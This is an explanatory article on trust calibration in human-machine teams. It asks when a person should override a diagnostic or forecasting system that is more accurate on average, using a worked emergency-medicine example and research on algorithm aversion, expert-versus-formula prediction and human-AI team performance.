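# Trust calibration in human-machine teams: when to override a system that is right more often than you

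## What it means to override a system that is right more often than you

Trust calibration means relying on an automated system as much as its reliability warrants, both overall and in each case. Here, a "system" is any machine that produces a prediction, recommendation or action that a person can overrule, from a five-line scoring formula to an autopilot or a large AI model. Overriding a system means making a final decision that differs from its recommendation. Some laws protect this power, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires measures that let people monitor high-risk AI systems and intervene in them (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*).

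Suppose a doctor in an emergency department examines a woman with chest pain and suspects a blood clot in her lung. The hospital's diagnostic system has processed the same scan and blood tests, and its output is "no clot". The hospital has compared the judgments of both with the final diagnoses of the last 1,000 such patients. The system was right in 900 cases and the doctor in 840. Their average accuracy, the share of all cases in a stated population that each gets right, is therefore 90% for the system and 84% for the doctor.

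That record favours the system more than the two percentages suggest. When the doctor and the system give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole gap of 60 patients comes from their disagreements. If they disagreed about 100 patients, the system was right about 80 of them and the doctor about 20. If the doctor knows nothing else about the woman with chest pain, the odds are four to one against the doctor's diagnosis, and they will be the same in later disagreements.

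So the record is a reason to follow the system every time. But a doctor who does so will give up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one about 20 times in 100. She knows this in advance, but not which 20 cases they will be. On grounds of accuracy, an override makes sense only if the present case differs from the rest in a way that puts the system's situational reliability (how often it is right in cases like this one) well below its average.

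### The four outcomes of a disagreement

A disagreement over a yes-or-no question can end in four ways.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person follows | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person overrides | Under-reliance | Correct override |

People can err by following the system when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Psychologists call the tendency behind over-reliance automation bias, which means accepting a system's output instead of checking for oneself. They call the tendency behind under-reliance algorithm aversion, which means avoiding a system even when it outperforms the alternative, especially after seeing it err.

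Experimenters use much the same grid under other names. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a correct override is "correct self-reliance" and under-reliance is "incorrect self-reliance". The classification starts from the answer a person gave before seeing the advice, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the person and the system disagreed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used an older convention, which counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. This convention would make the doctor's record look worse than it should. She and the system were both wrong about 80 patients, and all 80 would count as over-reliance although she would have made the same mistakes alone. Overriding could have corrected at most 20 of the system's 100 errors, because she disagreed with only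 those 20.

The labels "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" both depend on the truth, which the doctor learns later if she learns it at all. Following a recommendation that turns out wrong may still have been the best decision at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that ignoring this leads to contradictory diagnoses of what went wrong. Suppose the doctor cannot tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones, and overrides it in 10 of the 100 disagreements. Among the 90 she follows, the system is right in 72 and wrong in 18. Among the 10 she overrides, it is right in 8 and wrong in 2. A supervisor who counts 18 cases of over-reliance and 8 of under-reliance might tell her to trust the system less. Yet she should have followed it more, since she reached the right answer 74 times and would have reached it 80 times by never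 overriding.

Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining the terms over a series of decisions. A person's reliance level is the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They over-rely if their level is higher than a rational decision-maker's would be with the same information, and under-rely if it is lower. Both this usage and the table's, which classifies the outcome of a single case, are now common.

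### Two senses of calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and, as Raees and Papangelis note, people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

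In its first sense, calibration is a match between trust and the system's overall capability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when trust falls short. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for measuring trust while people use an AI system, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. Trust is miscalibrated if the difference exceeds a set threshold in either direction, and the threshold should be lower for riskier work. A doctor who believes the system is right in about 80 of every 100 disagreements is well calibrated in this sense.

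The other sense is the ability to tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. Lee and See divide this ability into three parts. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity means that trust applies to a particular function or mode rather than the whole machine, and temporal specificity means that trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment. A doctor with all three might rely heavily on the system for clots in the large arteries and much less when the patient moved during the scan.

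A person can have the first kind of calibration without the second. The doctor, knowing the system is wrong in a fifth of their disagreements, might override it in 20 out of 100. If her choice of cases is unrelated to where the system errs, the system will be right in 16 of the 20 she overrides and wrong in 16 of the 80 she follows. She will get 68 of the 100 right, compared with 80 if she had always followed the system. A colleague with the same level of reliance, who overrides exactly the 20 errors, will get all 100 right.

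Guo and colleagues separate the two failings by comparing three results. *R* is the best result anyone could reach with the information available, *R*ᵐ is the best result someone could reach while following the system as often as this person does, and *B* is the person's actual result. *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from following too often or too seldom, and *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from picking the wrong cases. (They divide both losses by the most that an ideal combination could gain over the better of the person and the system alone, which doesn't change each one's share of the total.) If the scans and notes contained enough to identify all 20 errors, *R* and *R*ᵐ are both 100 and *B* is 68, so the doctor's entire loss of 32 comes from picking the wrong cases, and she needs to learn what the errors look like. If the scans and notes contained no clue to the errors, *R* is 80, while *R*ᵐ and *B* are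 both 68, so her entire loss of 12 comes from overriding at all, and she needs to stop overriding.

A similar distinction applies to the system's own numbers. Many systems report a probability with each output, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) restates the usual requirement that this number be a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that the prediction is correct. If the probabilities are calibrated, nine in ten of the outputs marked 90% are right. Trust calibration, by contrast, is a property of the person using the system. Calibrated probabilities don't always help that person much. A system that attached "90%" to every one of the hospital's 1,000 patients would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing about which outputs to doubt.

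### Three reasons for overriding

So far, the doctor has disagreed with the system about a fact. She predicts a clot and the system does not. The system's record weighs most against this kind of override. To justify it, she needs a reason to think her judgment is better in this case, such as private information, meaning a relevant fact that she has and the system lacks.

She could also accept the prediction and reject the recommendation. Suppose the system puts the probability of a clot at 4% and recommends sending the patient home because its designers set the threshold for further testing at 5%. The doctor thinks 4% is about right. But this patient lives alone, three hours from a hospital, and an untreated clot could kill her there, so the doctor orders another test. She disagrees with the designers about how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The system's record of 900 in 1,000 can't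 resolve that disagreement, because a missed clot and a needless test each count as one error. Someone has to choose the threshold, and Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, describe the same choice in the design of alarms, where reducing missed events increases false alarms.

Or she may believe that the system has broken down. Perhaps the scan on the screen belongs to another patient. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, distinguish such failures from ordinary errors in decision aids for fighter aircraft. An aid that works by rules of thumb will occasionally raise a false alarm or plan a poor route even when it works as designed. In a breakdown, a tripped circuit breaker may disable a sensor, or a coding mistake or wrong database entry may corrupt the output while the hardware runs normally.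 The system's average accuracy already accounts for ordinary errors, but it is a poor guide during a breakdown because the hospital collected the data while the system was mostly working. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

The doctor's next step depends on why she wants to override the system. If she doubts the prediction, she needs more evidence about the patient. If she suspects a fault, she needs to check the inputs. If the issue is the harm a mistake could do, neither will help, and she has to consider how each possible mistake would affect this particular patient.

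### Advice, supervision and full automation

Who acts first also affects what an override involves. When a system gives advice, nothing happens until a person decides. Strong and colleagues describe several such arrangements in medicine, including AI as a second reader of scans and "propose-and-verify" work, in which the software drafts a note or a billing code and a clinician checks and signs it. The person can see any disagreement with the system, and following and overriding it are both deliberate choices.

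Under supervision, the system acts by itself and the person intervenes if necessary, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Doing nothing therefore counts as following the system. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong before deciding whether to override. Lee and See give the example of pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

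Full automation leaves nobody able to override at the moment of action. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, cites the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor to stop the reaction. It has to work instantly and without an operator, so almost the only thing that matters about it is statistical reliability. Accuracy can also justify removing the person. *Explain To Decide* (2023) allows that total reliance may be best where the automation is far better than the human. Whoever installs a fully automated system decides once, for all cases, whether to trust it. Some medical triage is only partly automated. The system handles part of the caseload and refers the rest to a specialist, who can override it only on the referred cases.

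### Where the research began

Engineers and psychologists who studied industrial automation raised these questions long before AI reached hospitals. In 1975 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that trust might govern how people deal with machines as it does how they deal with one another. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) credits the idea of calibrated trust to Bonnie Muir, whose 1987 paper described the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it performs. Muir recommended that designers make a machine's workings easier to interpret and state the limits of its performance. She also recommended giving users clear authority over which tasks to hand to the machine, and using training to find and correct the particular false beliefs that mislead them.

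Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. "Use" means voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" is neglect of automation that could have helped. They attribute much disuse to false alarms and to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 2% of normal checks will give about 20 false alarms for each real one, and operators may well stop listening. "Abuse" applies to designers and managers rather than operators, and means automating a job without regard for the effect on the people who must do the rest of it.

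In their review, Lee and See combined research on trust in automation with research on trust between people. They argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than simply more trust, and they discussed the rejection of useful machines alongside disasters caused by overtrust. In one of their cases, paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

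Researchers have since applied the framework to medical diagnosis, policing, investment and advice from large language models. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think it has been applied too widely. Calibration presupposes that someone can establish whether an output was correct, and that the person's goals stay fixed while they decide. Benk and Sokol accept it for well-defined problems. The doctor's question is one, since a later diagnosis can show whether there was a clot. Their counterexample is a hiker who asks an AI tool for a route with a storm coming. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. How much to trust the tool about distance was never the hiker's main problem.

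## What usually happens when people have the final say

The doctor who is right in 84% of cases and the system that is right in 90% are invented, but the situation is common. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the experts have seldom been more accurate.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success but much less accurate at predicting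 failure, and that they left many cases undecided.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 studies comparing the two methods. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines it, so the same facts always produce the same answer. The formula did at least as well as the person in all but one study, and a later correction turned that exception into a tie. In a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cautioned that almost all the studies were about predicting success in education or training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis.

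In one of those studies, extra information helped the experts little. Theodore Sarbin asked university counsellors to predict the first-term grades of 162 new students. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, plus several other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Among men, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with actual grades, compared with 0.45 for the equation (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Among women, the figures were 0.69 and 0.70.

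Later reviews, including one by Dawes, Faust and Meehl in *Science* in 1989, reached the same conclusion from more evidence. The best-known is a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. The judges ranged from complete novices to medical subspecialists. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the judge was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

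In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. The eight exceptions came from no particular field or profession. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and the experts' extra information, so these cases do little to identify a type of prediction at which experts reliably win. The 64 ties are less discouraging, because if a person and a formula are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, and overriding does no harm on average.

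### Why formulas win

Consistency accounts for part of the advantage. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg used 29 clinicians' judgments, made from personality-test profiles, of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation to predict the clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. Every equation predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician it was based on. It reflected the clinician's own ideas about which scores mattered but applied them the same way to every profile, which the clinician did not do. The improvement was small, but researchers have found it again in 15 studies of various tasks.

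A formula can also weigh each fact better than a person does. Grove and Meehl compare weighing evidence mentally to guessing the total for a full supermarket trolley by eye when the clerk could add it up. In their meta-analysis, formulas with weights fitted to data did best. But other research found that equal or even random weights do surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from adding up the right facts the same way every time.

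Whoever maintains a formula can check its predictions against outcomes and adjust it, whereas many professionals never learn how most of their predictions turned out. But even when researchers have supplied this feedback, people have remained less accurate than formulas. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges learned the right answer after each of 861 judgments and still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave four scores equal weight. Grove and Meehl conclude that feedback, when it helps at all, brings weaker judges closer to better ones but does not make the better ones more accurate than the formula.

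Experts can override a formula only if they see its answer, and seeing it might help them do better than either the formula or an unaided expert. In an early study by Melton, described in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by margins that could have been due to chance. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction, their own still tended to be less accurate, though the statistical significance was borderline. Poor predictors did as well as good ones once they could use the actuarial table. Having the formula helped the counsellors, but the formula alone would have given the most accurate predictions.

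### People working with AI

Experiments with AI have produced the same pattern on a much larger scale. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A combination that outperforms both has complementarity, which the researchers call synergy.

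They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread):

*g* = *J* × (average of the combination − average of the comparison group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

*J* corrects for small samples and is close to 1 for large ones. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If *g* is 0.5, people working with AI average about 65. If the AI alone averages 70 and *g* relative to the AI is −0.2, the combination averages about 68. Because *g* has no units, researchers can pool results for accuracy, speed and quality ratings, though a gain of 0.5 in speed may matter much less than the same gain in accuracy.

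In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) then reviewed an almost entirely different set of studies, on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents find peer-reviewed experiments and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new papers appear. By October 26, 2026, the agents had narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 results.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
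| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| *g* against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| *g* against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The automated process can misread papers, so Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different company re-examine samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full reading, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples, and they treat these only as a sanity check. The estimated gain over people alone may also be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

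Results vary widely around the averages. In the comparison with the better party, about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, describes only the uncertainty about the average, and the range in which a particular hospital's result should fall is much wider. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 unusual experiments out of 54, the average loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

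In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI when the AI alone was better than they were. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared with both people alone and the better of the two. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the earlier data assigned separate subtasks in advance. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone in 2026, but made no significant difference in 2024. These patterns don't establish causes, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

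The loss of 0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, those from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. These experiments may be unusual, if only because researchers can run that test only on tasks the AI can complete by itself. Because the figures 0.53 and −0.35 come from different sets of studies, subtracting one from the other does not show how far the AI was ahead of people. Many of the systems tested are also older than those now in use, because studies had to be peer reviewed to be included.

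### How much of the loss comes from overrides

Comparing the team with the better of the person and the AI working alone does not isolate the effect of overriding. In some experiments the person was better alone, so a loss there means the AI's advice led people away from answers they would have got right, which is over-reliance. Choosing the better of two measured averages also sets the standard slightly too high when the two are close, because one may be higher only by chance in that sample.

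A comparison with the AI alone comes closer. Where the AI gives an answer and the person either keeps it or changes it,

accuracy together = accuracy of the AI + share of its errors corrected − share of its right answers spoiled

with both shares counted out of all cases. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In every 100 reviews, then, people spoiled four more right answers than they corrected. In another task, which involved classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone managed 81% and the two together 90%. Here people corrected 17 more errors in every 100 than they introduced.

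The 2024 review found the same contrast across all its studies. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 when people were better alone, but adding people lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI when the AI was better alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of that loss must come from final answers that differed from the AI's. The 0.54 loss is the most relevant figure in either analysis for someone deciding whether to override a more accurate system, although it combines different kinds of task and measures of success.

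Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Their data cannot confirm this, but it would explain why the hotel-review readers made the AI's results worse and the bird classifiers did not. Like the hotel-review readers, the doctor is less accurate than her system, though the gap is much smaller (84% against 90%). With the system's help, she would probably be more accurate than she is alone, but less accurate than the system alone.

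### Why people reject a better system

People sometimes override a system because they have noticed something it missed, but in many experiments they rejected the better forecaster even though they had no extra information. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict how well business students had done, using the same application data as a statistical model. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, saw both sets, or saw neither. All of them then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus for the next ten students. Choosing the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants' own forecasts.

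Seeing the model at work made people less likely to choose it. The effect held in all four studies that varied what participants saw, including two in which they predicted airline traffic by state and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform. (When the analysis included only participants who had seen the model win, one airline study fell short of statistical significance, but a larger repetition did not.)

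The participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model forecast. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, though they seemed more willing to choose the model over someone else than over themselves.

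Later work suggests a different motive. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants in which each extra unit of error bothered people less than the one before. Suppose a model's forecasts are always off by 4, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The model has the smaller average error, 4 against 5. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, it averages 2 for the model and about 1.6 for the person, which makes the person preferable. Someone with these preferences will accept more bad forecasts for a better chance of a perfect one.

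That can be reasonable if only an exact answer has value, as in a competition with one prize. It's a poor reason to choose a less accurate forecast of hospital admissions, where large errors do the most damage. It doesn't apply to the doctor's question, because her diagnosis of a clot is either right or wrong.

People may also compare a system with an ideal instead of with themselves. In a study described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, participants who had learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Similarly, a doctor who is right in 84% of cases might reject a system that is right in 90% because it misses a standard of 95%, even though the doctor misses that standard by more.

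Professionals have more personal reasons to resist. Grove and Meehl mention fear of losing work and attachment to their self-image as experts. They also blame selective memory, because clinicians remember the case the formula would have gotten wrong and forget the cases they got wrong by making an exception to it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments in which people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The true weight was 164. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses. They measured the weight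 people gave it as

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that people moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 30% when it was labeled as coming from a person. At 45%, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after seeing advice of 163. Researchers whom they asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment expected the opposite.

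The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other advisers, while Dietvorst and colleagues usually had people choose between an algorithm and their own judgment after seeing the algorithm make errors. Most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen errors chose the algorithm too. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Forecasting experts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. People with the power to override a system are usually in a similar position, since they tend to be experts who have their own opinion and have seen the system fail.

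People who prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's may also rely on it too little. An average of 415 guesses is usually far better than a single guess, yet participants moved their own guesses less than halfway towards it.

### An advantage that faded

In chess, people who overruled machines helped for a time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Teams that combined the two beat strong computers playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines to examine the right positions.

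Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any person that a player who overrules one will usually choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and think for days, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. The amateurs' skill helped only while the programs had weaknesses that a person could spot. Success at overriding one version of a system is therefore weak evidence that the same person will succeed at overriding the next.

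### Following as the default

A person should follow a system that has the better record on similar cases, unless there is a specific reason to think the present case is different. For the doctor, this means accepting the system's answer of "no clot" if her only reason to doubt it is a different impression of the same scan and blood tests. Feeling confident is not enough, because the experts who lost to formulas were often confident too. Having seen the system make a mistake is not enough either, since its record already includes its mistakes.

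The default requires a record, because someone who has never compared their own accuracy with the system's cannot know whether they resemble the hotel-review readers or the bird classifiers. Grove and Meehl note that if only one or two clinicians in 100 beat a formula, a clinician needs evidence before claiming to be one of them. A clerk could collect that evidence by tallying hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Grove and Meehl also give little weight to the objection that a formula tested elsewhere may not suit local patients. The formula may lose some accuracy, as may an expert who trained elsewhere, but if it began well ahead, it will probably stay ahead unless the patients are very unusual.

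Good evidence about the case can justify departing from the default. The doctor may have a record of beating the system on patients of this kind, or know a decisive fact that it lacks, which Meehl called a broken-leg case. She may see signs that the system is faulty, or one of the two possible mistakes may be so much more harmful than the other that the default doesn't settle the matter. Grove and Meehl accept such exceptions but advise a high threshold for them. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated experts' deliberate exceptions from their ordinary inconsistency, so a few well-chosen overrides may still help despite the poor overall record of expert judgment.

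## From average accuracy to the case in hand

The hospital's comparison of the doctor and the system was unusually fair. Both judged the same 1,000 patients, those patients resembled the ones she will see next, and the comparison tested her own judgment rather than that of other doctors. Most published claims that a system beats people fall short on at least one of these points. Before deferring to a system because of such a claim, a person should find out whom the system beat, on which cases, with what information and by what measure.

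### Checking a claim: Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians averaged 36.1%. On 325 emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

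*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how a simulated case works. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full record and releases only what the diagnostician asks for. If the record lacks a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the request was off track. A third model scores the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, and a 4 means the diagnostician found the main disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment.

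The simulation seems to work as designed. When physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses in the 2025 version, they flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic judge about five, usually because the judge had been too strict.

The human competitors were generalists working alone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not include teams of specialists. It also reports that physicians scored 36% on the complex cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. In the 2025 version, the researchers barred 21 physicians from searching online, where they might have found the published cases. These physicians averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. In practice, many generalists would refer such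 a patient to a specialist, so the result is more relevant to a lone doctor in a remote clinic than to a hospital team.

The journal chooses its cases for their difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients in the 2025 version was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who had none. The test would not penalize a system for diagnosing something serious in everyone, but such a system would be dangerous in an emergency department, where many people with chest pain turn out to be fine. The emergency records added in 2026 are more typical, and on them the system's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to about 34.

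The doctors and the AI had the same information, all of it text, which makes the comparison even but also limits it. *SDBench*, the page about the benchmark by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the sources as detailed case reports and hospital records, so clinicians had already examined the patients and put the findings into words. A doctor who notices that a patient looks much sicker than her blood tests suggest has private information, and the simulation gave physicians no chance to gather any.

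The study measured the accuracy of the final diagnosis and estimated the cost of the tests, but it did not measure whether patients would have received better treatment or recovered. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent assessments. The planned study will test how well the system can triage people in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

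None of these limits is likely to explain the 47-point gap on the cases tested. A generalist with a baffling patient and no specialist to call has good reason to consult such a system and give its answer more weight than their own. But the study is weak evidence about whether the emergency doctor should accept "no clot" for the woman with chest pain, and the hospital's own record is much better evidence.

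### An average depends on the mix of cases

Pooling Microsoft's two sets of cases would give the AI about 82% and the physicians about 42%. These figures depend on the mix of 304 difficult cases and 325 emergency ones, which no hospital's patients are likely to match. Any average accuracy is a weighted mean of this sort:

average accuracy = (share of cases of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2) + …

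A system can therefore have an excellent average and still do badly on a rare kind of case. Suppose a second hospital has a system that is right 90% of the time and a doctor who is right 80% of the time. Of its last 1,000 patients, 950 were ordinary and 50 were unusual in a way that could affect the system's accuracy, such as past surgery that had changed how their scans look.

| | Patients | System right | Doctor right |
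| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 950 | 874 (92%) | 760 (80%) |
| Unusual | 50 | 26 (52%) | 40 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

The system does little better than chance on the unusual patients, and the doctor should override it whenever she disagrees about one of them. If she could always recognise these 50 patients, using her own judgment on them and the system's on the other 950 would give 40 + 874 = 914 right answers, or 91.4%.

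In practice she will sometimes misjudge which patients are unusual. Suppose she flags 80% of the unusual patients but also 10% of the ordinary ones, and uses her own answer for everyone she flags. Deciding for 40 unusual patients gains 40 × (0.80 − 0.52) = 11.2 right answers, but deciding for 95 ordinary patients loses 95 × (0.92 − 0.80) = 11.4. The hospital would have done slightly better if she had never overridden the system, even though she caught 80% of the cases where she should.

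Whether flagging pays depends on the share of flagged patients who are truly unusual. Call this share *p*. Each flagged patient brings an average gain of 0.28 × *p* and an average loss of 0.12 × (1 − *p*). These are equal when

*p* = 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30

So at least 30% of the patients she flags must be unusual for her overrides to break even. Of the 135 she flags, 40 are unusual, or 29.6%. In general, the break-even share is the system's lead on ordinary cases divided by the sum of that lead and the person's lead on unusual ones. The person therefore has to be more selective when the system has a bigger lead on ordinary cases.

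False flags do so much damage because there are 19 ordinary patients for every unusual one. If the doctor learned to recognise all 50 unusual patients but still flagged 10% of the ordinary ones, she would gain 2.6 right answers overall. If she still missed a fifth of the unusual patients but halved her false flags, she would gain 5.5. Someone in her position usually has more to gain from dropping weak reasons for suspicion than from looking for new ones.

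The calculation assumes that the doctor is as accurate on the patients she flags as on others of the same kind. She may do better if she tends to flag patients whose condition she understands well, or worse if she tends to flag the ones who confuse her. Even if she recognised every unusual patient, she could correct at most 24 of the system's 100 errors, because the other 76 were on ordinary patients.

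A system can do worse after a move to another hospital, even with the same software, if more of the patients there are unusual. On these figures, at a surgical centre where 30% of patients are unusual, it would be right in 80% of cases, as often as the doctor. At one where half are unusual, it would be right in 72%, so she should no longer follow it by default.

### Which group does this patient belong to?

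The hospital in the example sorted its patients into two kinds, but it could have sorted them in many other ways. Suppose the woman with chest pain is 34 and pregnant, has kidney disease, and moved during the scan. The system might be right for 94% of women under 40, 85% of pregnant patients, and 75% of patients who moved. She belongs to all three groups, and the figure for all patients is 90%. Choosing which of these figures to use for her is an example of what philosophers call the reference-class problem.

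The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. He imagined a man of fifty with tuberculosis and asked how likely he was to live to sixty-one. Statistics for men of fifty would give one answer, and statistics for people with tuberculosis another. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. He responds by treating every probability as conditional. There is a probability that the system is right given that the patient is pregnant, and another given that she moved, but no single probability for her alone. This removes the puzzle of which figure is the true one but, as Hájek accepts, leaves open the practical question of which should guide a decision.

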